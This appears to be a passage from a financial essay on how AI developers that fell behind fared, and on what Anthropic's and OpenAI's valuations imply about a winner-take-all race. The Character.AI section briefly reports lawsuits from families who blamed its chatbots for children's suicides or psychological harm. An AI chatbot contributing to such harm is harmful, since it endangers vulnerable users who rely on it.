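No developer has reached superintelligence, but several have stopped competing to build the best models or never came close to having them, and what their owners received is mostly known. This section covers eleven developers, including both survivors and failures. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI are American start-ups whose leading researchers left for larger companies in 2024. Stability AI in Britain, Aleph Alpha in Germany, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are independent start-ups outside the United States and China, which dominate AI. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong. xAI and Meta's model division belong to much larger companies. Hardly any of the eleven ever had the best language model, so most failed to catch up rather than losing a lead.

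### Licensing the model and hiring the staff

Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, and in 2023 investors valued the company at $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 employees. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, Microsoft also agreed to pay Inflection about $620 million for a licence to its models and about $30 million for giving up any legal claims over the hiring, which together come to more than $9 million per employee.

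In a licence-and-hire deal like this one, a large company recruits a start-up's best people and pays to use its technology, but doesn't buy the start-up. Microsoft had little interest in Inflection's products. Fortune (2024) reports that a spokesperson called the payment necessary to make the investors whole and to prevent lawsuits accusing the recruits of taking trade secrets.

The arrangement also has advantages over a takeover. Competition authorities can delay or block a takeover, and the buyer inherits the company's debts and lawsuits. American senators warned in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office that companies can structure such deals to avoid regulators' scrutiny. Britain's competition authority nevertheless decided in 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but let it stand.

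A hypothetical start-up shows how investors can get their money back while the company declines. It has raised $400 million by selling preferred shares and has $150 million left. It earns $30 million a year and spends $130 million, mostly on training models, so it has 18 months to find more money.

1. A large company hires 70 of its 100 employees and pays it $330 million for a licence and a promise not to sue. The start-up now has $480 million.
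2. It pays its investors $440 million, 10% more than they put in, and cancels their shares. They accept because the alternative is to keep funding a company that is behind.
3. The 30 remaining employees own the company, which still has $40 million, its name, its customers and its current model. They stop training new models, because they can't afford it and the people who knew how have left.
4. Costs fall to $50 million a year, so the company loses $20 million a year and can last two years. Its model ages in the meantime, and customers start to leave.
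5. New investors see little reason to put money in, so the company shrinks, sells itself cheaply or closes.

Inflection's investors did better than Microsoft's payment suggests. Siegler, in *This is Expensive Coffee*, quotes a report that investors in the first round, of $225 million, would get back 1.5 times their money, and those in the later $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. That totals about $1.77 billion, or $1.1 billion more than Microsoft paid. Inflection had raised the $1.3 billion only nine months earlier and probably hadn't spent much of it, so investors were largely getting their own money back. If some of them had invested cloud credits instead of cash, as Siegler suspects, the payout would have been smaller.

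The founders and employees also seem to have done worse than the investors, at least on their shares. Paying every shareholder 1.1 times the price at the $4 billion valuation would have cost $4.4 billion, far more money than Inflection could have had. Preferred stock lets investors collect before common shareholders. The employees' main reward was jobs at Microsoft.

What was left of Inflection tried to hand back some of its rented computing power and turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White (Tech Brew, *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, 2025). It has since returned to consumers as well. In July 2026 it launched Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative (Inflection AI, 2026). Pi Journeys runs on fine-tuned models, which are existing models adapted with further training.

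Adept, which was building software to operate other programs from written instructions, got a smaller rescue. It could not sustain the cost of building models without raising more money, and looked for a buyer, approaching Meta among others, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and about two-thirds of its staff, and licensed its technology. Semafor reports that investors would roughly recoup the $414 million they had put in, and that about $25 million would go to the company itself. If 30 people had stayed at $300,000 a year each, the $25 million would have covered their pay for less than three years, with nothing spent on computing.

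### Character.AI from start to finish

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate celebrities, fictional characters and characters that users invent. In 2023 investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. De Freitas said at the time that he wasn't worried about competition from Google, because it "will never do anything fun".

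Both founders of Character.AI went back to Google in August 2024. Google also hired about 30 of the company's researchers and got a non-exclusive licence to its models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) puts the deal at $2.7 billion. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) explains that engineers like these founders don't want to spend time raising money, even when investors are willing to provide it.

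Character.AI's investors did very well. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reports that the price for their shares valued the company at $2.5 billion. That was half the $5 billion valuation Character.AI had discussed with investors in 2023, but two and a half times its last actual valuation. The investors who paid $150 million for about 15% of the company would have received about $375 million a year and a half later.

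Employees got cash at the same price for the shares they had already earned, according to techyes. Eulerpool adds that they also received a stake in the reorganised company. About 140 of them stayed at the company, which had lost its founders and most of its leading researchers.

Two months later Character.AI stopped building large language models and switched to open-weight models, including Meta's Llama. It said that competing had become "insanely expensive" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*). That same week OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly asked the investors not to back rivals such as Anthropic and xAI.

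Free models removed the cost of training, but the company still had to pay for chips every time somebody chatted with a character. It also faced lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for their children's suicides or psychological harm. Google was a defendant too, even though it had licensed the technology instead of buying the company. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the cases without admitting liability.

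Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and warned that it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports from the court filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Grogan argues that profits will move from model makers to applications, but an application built on free models can still lose money on every user.

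Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up in November and backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, won the app with a bid of over $32 million in an auction that ended in early December. It had sought the platform's data for $10 million, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million for a business with 21 million user accounts, or a little over a dollar per account.

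Disney is paying another $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. In 2025 Disney had ordered the company to stop using its characters without permission. The two bids together come to just over 2% of the $2.5 billion valuation at which investors had sold their stakes. Neither sale was final in early December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives December 7 and 8 as the dates of the court hearing. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to the transfer of users' chats, and the company says that no under-18s' accounts will go to the buyer.

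The venture investors lost nothing in the bankruptcy because they had already been paid. Anyone who still held shares has to wait behind the creditors and will probably get nothing. Excite's shareholders were wiped out because they still owned their company when it failed. Google's purchase also proved temporary, since Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after returning, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026).

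### Living on a richer company's money

xAI had no trouble raising money. In January 2026 it raised $20 billion at a valuation of about $230 billion. In February SpaceX took it over, paying in SpaceX shares at a price that valued xAI at $250 billion, so even its newest investors had a paper gain of almost 9% within weeks. Musk ran both companies, however, and no outside buyer tested the price. For xAI, the merger brought a share of the income from rocket launches and satellite internet.

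The merger didn't make xAI a leading AI developer. In IBTimes UK's *'Godfather of AI' Says xAI Can't Compete with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls xAI a "failure". LeCun isn't neutral, since he left Meta to start his own AI company, but Pejic also thinks that Grok and Meta's Llama lack clout in the market.

But SpaceX, which owns xAI, can also make money by selling computing power to other AI developers. IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month, which works out to 42 months for the full $6.3 billion. Google and Anthropic had already committed $26 billion. So a company that is behind can still bring in a lot of money from its chips. The combined $32 billion is revenue, though, and SpaceX still has to pay for the chips, buildings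 and electricity.

Meta's model division has never had a valuation of its own. After its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. This resembled a licence-and-hire deal, except that the company that had fallen behind was the buyer. Meta's operating profit that year was about $83 billion, nearly six times the price of the stake.

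A parent company with that much income can fund a money-losing division for a long time, as Microsoft did with Bing. Meta lost about $19 billion on virtual reality and smart glasses in 2025, and its shareholders can't easily stop such spending because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta's AI also improves the advertising and recommendations that bring in its money, so its AI division can be worth having even if nobody outside the company pays for a model.

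### National customers and private installations

Some organisations will accept a weaker model if it runs on their own machines, or if the supplier is subject to their own country's courts. A defence ministry may not want to depend on a foreign company that can cut off its access, and a bank may not be allowed to send customers' records abroad.

Mistral has built its business on such customers. It releases many of its models with open weights and charges for more capable ones, for hosting, and for fitting them into a customer's systems. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML led an investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, or about $14 billion. Early in 2026 Mistral's sales were running at more than $400 million a year, an amount Anthropic took in about every two days in the third quarter.

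Cohere, whose founders include another inventor of the transformer, sells mainly to businesses and governments and installs its models on its customers' own computers. It never tried to win a mass audience for a chatbot. Its investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025.

Aleph Alpha began as a German rival to OpenAI. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million, but much of that was research money and promised orders, not payment for shares. In 2024 it gave up competing on models and turned to software that helps governments and companies use other developers' models safely. In April 2026 Cohere agreed to combine with it. The deal reportedly valued the two at about $20 billion and gave Aleph Alpha's owners about a tenth. If so, their stake was worth about $2 billion on paper, though a stake in a private company is hard to sell.

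National demand protects a developer only while governments think a weaker domestic model is good enough. If a foreign superintelligence could design better weapons or medicines, a government might give up some independence to get it. It might instead spend far more on a domestic developer to stay independent.

### Giving models away

Stability AI shows the financial risk of releasing open weights. It released Stable Diffusion, a popular program for making images, in August 2022, and two months later investors valued the company at $1 billion. But anyone could run the program without paying Stability, which still had large computing bills. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. New investors put in a reported $80 million and took over that summer, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt, which they rarely do when a company's shares are worth much.

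Several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left Stability AI to found Black Forest Labs, which investors valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025. Stability's investors had no claim on that value. Stability now sells image and music tools to media companies. Inflection's investors were paid when its researchers left for Microsoft, because Microsoft was rich and wanted to avoid a lawsuit.

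Zhipu and MiniMax also release open-weight models, and both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu sells largely to Chinese companies and public bodies. MiniMax earns most of its money abroad, partly from Talkie, a companion app much like Character.AI's. In 2024 Zhipu lost more than nine times its revenue of about $43 million, and MiniMax lost about 15 times its revenue of $30 million. Investors nevertheless valued Zhipu at about $7 billion and MiniMax at about $13 billion at the end of their first days of trading, and both share prices rose several-fold in the following weeks. Those prices reflect hopes of growth, since neither company's business justified them at the time.

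### Counting the outcomes

The table uses each company's last reasonably well-established valuation, which for some private companies is more than a year old. Outcomes are those for investors unless otherwise noted.

| Developer | Valuation | What happened | What investors and staff received | Status in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $4 billion, 2023 | Microsoft licensed its models and hired most staff, 2024 | Investors got 1.1 to 1.5 times their money; most staff got jobs at Microsoft | Small, still launching products | Bought at a gain |
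| Adept | Over $1 billion, 2023 | Amazon licensed its technology and hired about two-thirds of staff, 2024 | Investors roughly got their money back | Little public activity | Sold for a fraction |
| Character.AI | $2.5 billion, 2024 | Google deal, 2024; bankruptcy, October 2026 | Investors got 2.5 times the last share price; staff got cash and a stake in the remainder | App sold for over $32 million, subject to court approval | Bought at a gain; later owners probably wiped out |
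| Stability AI | $1 billion, 2022 | Rescue by new investors, 2024 | New investors took control; several leading researchers left | Sells tools to media companies | Sold for a fraction, as far as anyone outside can tell |
| Aleph Alpha | Not published | Gave up competing on models, 2024; deal with Cohere, 2026 | Owners got shares in the combined company | Combining with Cohere | Bought at a gain, on paper |
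| Cohere | $7 billion, 2025; reportedly $20 billion with Aleph Alpha, 2026 | Sells private installations to businesses | Investors and staff keep their shares | Independent | Smaller but valuable |
| Mistral | About $14 billion, 2025 | Sells to European companies and governments | Investors and staff keep their shares | Independent | Smaller but valuable |
| xAI | $250 billion, 2026 | Merged into SpaceX, February 2026 | Shareholders got SpaceX shares | Part of SpaceX, which rents computing power to rivals | Bought at a gain, on paper |
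| Meta's model division | Never valued separately | Reorganised after Llama 4, 2025 | Meta's shareholders bear the cost | Funded by advertising | Smaller but valuable |
| Zhipu | About $7 billion at listing, 2026 | Went public in Hong Kong | Shareholders can sell on the stock market | Listed, releases open-weight models | Smaller but valuable |
| MiniMax | About $13 billion at listing, 2026 | Went public in Hong Kong | Shareholders can sell on the stock market | Listed, releases open-weight models | Smaller but valuable |

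Five of the eleven developers are smaller but valuable, four were bought at a gain and two were sold for a fraction of their peak value. None wiped out the investors who funded its attempt to build frontier models, although Character.AI's later owners will probably lose everything. Of the four bought at a gain, only Inflection and Character.AI gave their investors that gain in cash. Aleph Alpha's and xAI's owners received shares in another company, as Lycos's owners did when they sold to Terra, so their gains depend on what happens to that company.

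This count may look worse later, because investors poured money into AI throughout the period. The same count of search engines in January 2000 would have included Excite and AltaVista among those bought at a gain, but within four years Excite was bankrupt and AltaVista had sold for a tiny fraction of its earlier price. The eleven are also well-known developers that had already raised a lot of money. Small ones that closed quietly probably returned less to investors.

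Rescues also depend on a buyer that can afford them. The $2.7 billion Google paid for Character.AI's people and technology equaled about ten days of its parent company's 2024 profit. No company could as easily repay the investors in a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In a crash, Microsoft, Google and Amazon might also want to save their money when the most start-ups would need rescuing.

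Superintelligence would make this exit harder even if the large companies stayed rich. Microsoft, Amazon and Google paid mainly for researchers, who were scarce. A company whose AI could do research better than any person would have little reason to pay $9 million for each employee of a defeated rival, and the other companies still in the race might no longer have the money. Computing power would probably keep its value longer than research staff would. xAI's owner would therefore still have something to sell to the winner, while Inflection and Adept, whose main asset was their staff, might have had nothing.

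## What share prices and spending imply about the losers

Investors have put prices on the two developers that own little besides their AI businesses. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI sold shares privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors could reasonably have paid these prices even if they expected every developer except one to end up worthless, so the prices don't show that they expected both companies to do well.

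### What the two companies are worth

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), but Pejic notes that people had expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

Published valuations of Anthropic differ mainly because journalists multiply the share price by different numbers of shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced headlines from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion to the same proposed price range. The low figures use the share count in Anthropic's filing. The high ones are fully diluted, so they also count shares that people have a right to receive but don't yet hold, such as employees' unexercised options. At $78 a share, the lowest and highest valuations imply about 12.4 billion and 18 billion shares.

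On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion, but multiplying its listed price of $96 by its count of 7.58 billion shares gives only $728 billion. That share count probably leaves out some of the shares that don't trade. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, held mainly by its business partners, have the same claim on profits as the listed Class A shares, so a valuation should include both.

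| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google Finance | 7.58 billion | $0.63 trillion | $0.91 trillion |
| In the filing | About 12.4 billion | $1.03 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Fully diluted | About 18 billion | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since the sale. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They fell to $73.85 the following week, then closed above $100 for the first time on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). The latest close is $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

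OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is a negotiated price. In September the company sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but it found too little demand and settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). Reports agree on the valuation but differ on how much OpenAI raised. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gave $11 billion on November 6. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gave $15 billion, citing CNBC. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company hadn't planned the round and that a news report prompted it (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*).

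An investment of $15 billion buys only 1.2% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion, so the price reflects the opinion of a few buyers. Such valuations also usually price common shares the same as the investors' preferred shares, although common shares are worth less. The finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), estimated that this practice overstated the value of 135 highly valued American start-ups by an average of 48%.

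### The odds behind the prices

Suppose that only Anthropic and OpenAI can win, that the winner will be worth V in today's money, and that the loser will be worth nothing. Each company is then worth its chance of winning multiplied by V. The two chances add up to 1, so the two valuations add up to V:

V = $1.5 trillion + $1.25 trillion = $2.75 trillion.

Anthropic's chance of winning would be 1.5/2.75, or about 55%, and OpenAI's about 45%. Investors would be valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion while thinking it more likely than not to end up worthless.

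Google is a serious contender too. If it has a one-third chance of winning, Anthropic and OpenAI share the remaining two-thirds. Their combined value of $2.75 trillion is then two-thirds of V, the winner's value, so V is about $4.1 trillion. Anthropic's chance falls to 36% and OpenAI's to 30%. All three could have high share prices even if everybody knew that two of them would fail.

At an Anthropic share price of $119.68, with only two contenders, the prize rises to $3.4 trillion and Anthropic's odds of winning rise to 63%. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because its share price has not changed since early November.

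A share price reflects only the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, so very different beliefs can lead to the same price. A 36% chance of $4.1 trillion and a 3.75% chance of $40 trillion are both worth about $1.5 trillion. A prize of $4.1 trillion is small for a company that could do any cognitive work in the world, since the chip maker Nvidia has been worth more. Investors may doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, or that its owner would be allowed to keep the profits.

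The same prices make sense without a single winner. If investors pay 25 times a mature company's yearly profit, Anthropic needs to earn $60 billion a year and OpenAI $50 billion. In a more detailed calculation, PitchBook (2026) found that Anthropic's previous valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. Scaling that in proportion to a $1.5 trillion valuation gives roughly $540–700 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter sales are equivalent to $68 billion a year, so they would have to grow about 70% a year to reach even the lower figure by 2030.

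PitchBook also estimated that if cheaper competition pushed the margin below 35%, Anthropic would be worth 70% to 81% less, or about $180–290 billion. Someone who bought at $83 would lose more than four-fifths of their money, but the company would still be one of the more valuable in the world.

Financial Times journalists, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), suspect that OpenAI dreads becoming the Lyft to somebody else's Uber or the Pepsi to somebody else's Coca-Cola. At the end of 2025, PepsiCo was worth roughly two-thirds as much as Coca-Cola, while Lyft was worth about a twentieth as much as Uber. If the leading AI developer were worth $1.5 trillion, a rival would be worth about $1 trillion at PepsiCo's ratio and about $75 billion at Lyft's.

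### Whether one company's good news hurts its rivals

The views make different predictions about how share prices move together. In a race for a fixed prize, one company's gains must equal its rivals' losses. If a new model raised Anthropic's chance of winning a $2.75 trillion prize from 55% to 60%, Anthropic would gain about $140 billion and OpenAI would lose the same amount. If several companies will survive, good news for one may help the others too, because it shows that customers want AI. If models are becoming interchangeable, a cheap new one should hurt every company that sells models and help the companies that use them.

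News can change the size of the prize as well as the odds of winning it. Suppose the new model also convinces investors that the prize is 10% larger, and OpenAI's chance of winning falls from 45% to 42%. OpenAI's value rises from $1.24 trillion to $1.27 trillion, even though its rival has pulled ahead and only one of them can win. Prices that rise together are therefore weak evidence against a winner-take-all race. A fall in one company's price on good news about a rival is better evidence for such a race.

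AI companies' shares mostly moved together in the days around Anthropic's listing. On November 20 Anthropic's shares fell 8.5%, while those of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD fell about 14% and 13%, according to *Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026). But Nvidia was also facing a reported accounting investigation, and technology shares had been falling before Anthropic listed. Nvidia and AMD also supply AI developers rather than compete with them, so even a strict winner-take-all race doesn't imply that their shares should rise when Anthropic's fall.

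OpenAI's fundraising is a little more informative. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that investors were cutting their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares before Anthropic listed. Anthropic then listed at less than people had hoped, which added to the pressure on OpenAI. If the two companies were competing for a fixed prize, Anthropic's disappointment should have made OpenAI more attractive instead. This suggests that investors were marking down AI developers as a group. But Pejic also sees rivalry, and asks why anyone would choose OpenAI over Anthropic without a heavy discount when OpenAI has lower revenue and much larger losses.

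Two earlier episodes point in different directions. On January 27, 2025, after DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value while Meta rose about 2% and Apple about 3%. Investors evidently thought that cheap models would hurt the company selling the most expensive input, chips, and help companies that put AI into other products. In November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 to good reviews, Alphabet's shares climbed and those of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company with a large stake in OpenAI, fell about 10% in a day. Google's gain appears to have hurt one of OpenAI's owners, but SoftBank's shares had already been falling for weeks, and the Tokyo market had been closed the day before, so the one-day drop reflected two days of news.

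A proper test would remove the movements of the whole market. Suppose OpenAI's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as AI shares overall. If AI shares rise 2% on the day Anthropic releases a model, OpenAI's should rise 3%. If they rise only 1%, the release probably lowered OpenAI's shares by about 2%. An economist would repeat this for dozens of releases, because other news may move the price on any one day. Nobody can do this yet for the two leading developers, since OpenAI has no daily share price. Faisal reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing until the first half of 2027.

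Google will be awkward to include even then, because it is both a rival to Anthropic and an investor in it. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes how much the two companies have at stake. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic, for example, a $300 billion rise in Anthropic's value would make Google's stake worth $30 billion more, which could hide a similar loss in its own AI business.

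### Why rivals overspend

Developers that believe in a winner-take-all race will spend most of the prize trying to win it. The economist Gordon Tullock described the standard model in 1980, with lobbyists competing for a government favour in mind. A rival that spends x, while all the others together spend Y, wins the prize V with a chance of x/(x + Y), as if each dollar bought a lottery ticket. Its expected profit is

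V × x/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², so it keeps spending until that falls to $1. If there are N equal rivals, each spending the same amount, Y is (N − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = V(N − 1)/N².

With four rivals and a $4 trillion prize, each spends $4 trillion × 3/16 = $0.75 trillion, for a total of $3 trillion. The winner nets $3.25 trillion, and the three losers lose $0.75 trillion each.

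| Rivals for a $4 trillion prize | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 4 | $0.75 trillion | $3 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
| 8 | $0.44 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $0.06 trillion |

Every rival in the model expects a profit, so none is foolish to compete. But all four would be better off if they agreed to spend a tenth as much, because each would still have a 25% chance of winning. If three of them kept to the agreed $75 billion each, however, the fourth could raise its chance to 76% by spending about $724 billion. An agreement to slow down would save the developers' shareholders a great deal of money, but only if someone enforced it.

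Developers can resell their data centres, so they spend more on the race. If a rival can get back 40 cents of each dollar it spends, each dollar costs it only 60 cents, so it spends $1.25 trillion instead of $0.75 trillion. It still loses $0.75 trillion if it fails. But if several losers sell at the same time, they may get far less than 40 cents on the dollar.

Parekh puts Anthropic's promises to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, both close to what the formula gives for four rivals. Some of that match is luck, because the $4 trillion prize is an assumption. Much of the computing power will also serve paying customers, so two companies in a growing oligopoly might sign the same contracts.

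These promises also affect the calculation of odds from share prices, because a shareholder pays today's price and then bears the spending still to come. If shareholders had to cover all of that spending, with no money from customers, the prize in a two-company race would have to be $4.4 trillion ($2.75 trillion plus $1.65 trillion), but the odds would stay at 55 to 45.

### How computing contracts can wipe out shareholders

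Anthropic has borrowed little for a company of its size, but it has committed to spending far more on computing. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports $6.2 billion of debt and about $900 billion of signed leases and other computing deals, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months. If the rest came due evenly over the next five years, Anthropic would owe about $165 billion a year, or 2.4 times its current yearly sales.

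A promise to buy computing power can ruin shareholders just as a loan can. Company C, a hypothetical developer, has never borrowed. It has $100 billion in cash and has promised to pay $100 billion a year for computing power for five years. Then a rival releases a better model, and Company C's revenue settles at $80 billion a year. Staff and other non-computing costs are $20 billion a year.

1. Company C loses $40 billion a year, so its cash lasts two and a half years.
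2. It files for bankruptcy with $250 billion still to pay on its contracts. American law lets a bankrupt company abandon contracts like these, but the suppliers can claim what they lose.
3. The suppliers rent the machines to other customers for 60% of the old price and claim the missing 40%, which is $100 billion.
4. Without the contracts, Company C can buy just the computing power it needs, for $50 billion a year. It now makes a profit of $10 billion a year, and a buyer pays $80 billion for it.
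5. The suppliers get 80 cents on the dollar. Shareholders come after them and get nothing.

Company C still has customers paying $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current sales. It failed because it couldn't cut its computing bill when its revenue fell. inter.capital describes the same risk for Anthropic, whose customers pay by the token while its computing bill is fixed by contract.

Some of the promises are less firm than the totals suggest. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but inter.capital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to nearer $4 billion. The published total also changes quickly. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October filing. Some suppliers own shares in the developers they supply, and might accept later payments rather than lose their stake in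 a bankruptcy.

OpenAI has less room for error. Sharp (2026), in the investment newsletter *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*, writes that its $750 billion runs to 2030, an average of nearly $190 billion a year from 2027. Sharp puts OpenAI's sales at $50 billion a year and says they have been flat for two months, whereas Parekh puts them on track for about $70 billion. Sharp thinks OpenAI probably still has more than $100 billion in cash, enough to cover more than two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. The losses will grow, however, if the bills rise faster than sales.

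### Whether this is a bubble

In a bubble, share prices rise above what a company's likely profits can justify, because buyers expect to sell to someone else for more. Most companies in a winner-take-all race can fail without the race being a bubble. If three companies each have a one-third chance of a $4.1 trillion prize, they are worth $4.1 trillion together, even though two of them will fail. It would be a bubble if investors valued the three at more than that in total.

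AI companies can together be valued at more than the prize if each one's shareholders are the people most optimistic about its chances. Suppose Anthropic's owners think it has a 50% chance of winning, OpenAI's owners give their company 45% and Google's give theirs 40%. Those chances add up to 135%, so the three companies together cost 35% more than the prize. Sceptics normally correct this by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. They can't easily do this with a private company like OpenAI. Even at Anthropic, the 980 million shares sold in November were only about 5% of the fully diluted total, so a small group of enthusiasts can set the price of the whole company.

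Anthropic's business does not easily explain why its shares rose from $73.85 to $119.68 in under two weeks. The rise added about $825 billion to the company's fully diluted value, more than 12 times its annual sales at the third-quarter rate. Pejic attributes the rebound to reports that Anthropic's models may have broken some encryption standards and to the company's inclusion in an MSCI share index. Models that can break encryption might bring future profits, but joining an index only obliges funds that track it to buy the shares.

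Some of the money also comes from Anthropic's suppliers. Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic raised. Anthropic buys computing power from Google. Harrison Rolfes, the Morningstar analyst, calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times Anthropic's annual sales at July's rate. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is also about 31 times its annual sales, at the third-quarter rate.

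The best reply to the comparison with dot-com companies is that the customers are real. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion a year earlier, while many dot-com companies had hardly any sales. Its net loss of $104 billion in that period is mostly an accounting effect. Investors had lent it money through notes they could exchange for shares, and as the shares rose in value, the notes counted as a larger debt. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before the listing, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

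Investors have also been choosy, whereas in a mania people usually buy whatever is on offer. They paid less for Anthropic than the company had hoped, and many refused to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients were interested, and that getting existing investors to put in more took "lots of arm twisting".

Real sales don't settle the question, though, because some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, as the buyers of banner advertisements did in 1999. Good technology can also be a bad investment if the price is too high. Anthropic could keep growing for years and still be worth less than $1.5 trillion if competition cut its margins.

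### Who would bear the losses

The earliest investors are the safest. Amazon paid $8 billion for its stake in Anthropic, which was worth $60.6 billion on Amazon's books in February, so the stake would have to fall about 87% before Amazon lost any of its original money. Amazon has since taken on more risk. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an option to invest up to $5 billion more and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power.

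The public bought later and paid more. People who got shares at $83 had gained about 7% by the end of the second day, by Singh's calculation, while those who bought when trading opened had lost a fifth of their money. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, reports that the first-day jump cost Anthropic about $20 billion it could have raised by charging more. That money went to the people who were allowed to buy at $83, and part of it came from those who bought from them. Index funds now hold the shares too, so many people with pensions will bear part of any loss without having chosen to invest in Anthropic. Some small funds are far more exposed. One had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic before the listing, so an 80% fall would cost its investors about 14% of their money.

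Employees of the losing developers could lose their jobs and most of their savings at the same time, because much of their pay is in shares. Employees of private companies are worse off than those of listed ones because they can sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

The losses could also spread to companies that never made a model. Sharp warns of a chain reaction if OpenAI gets into trouble, because large technology companies are counting on its $750 billion. In 2025 OpenAI signed a contract reportedly worth $300 billion with Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to find other tenants, probably at lower rents.

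Something similar happened to the companies that built the internet's cables. Global Crossing laid fibre-optic lines under the oceans in the late 1990s, expecting demand to keep growing rapidly, and went bankrupt in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion. Its shareholders got nothing, and its lenders got back only part of their money. Two Asian companies agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company, and the cables kept carrying traffic.
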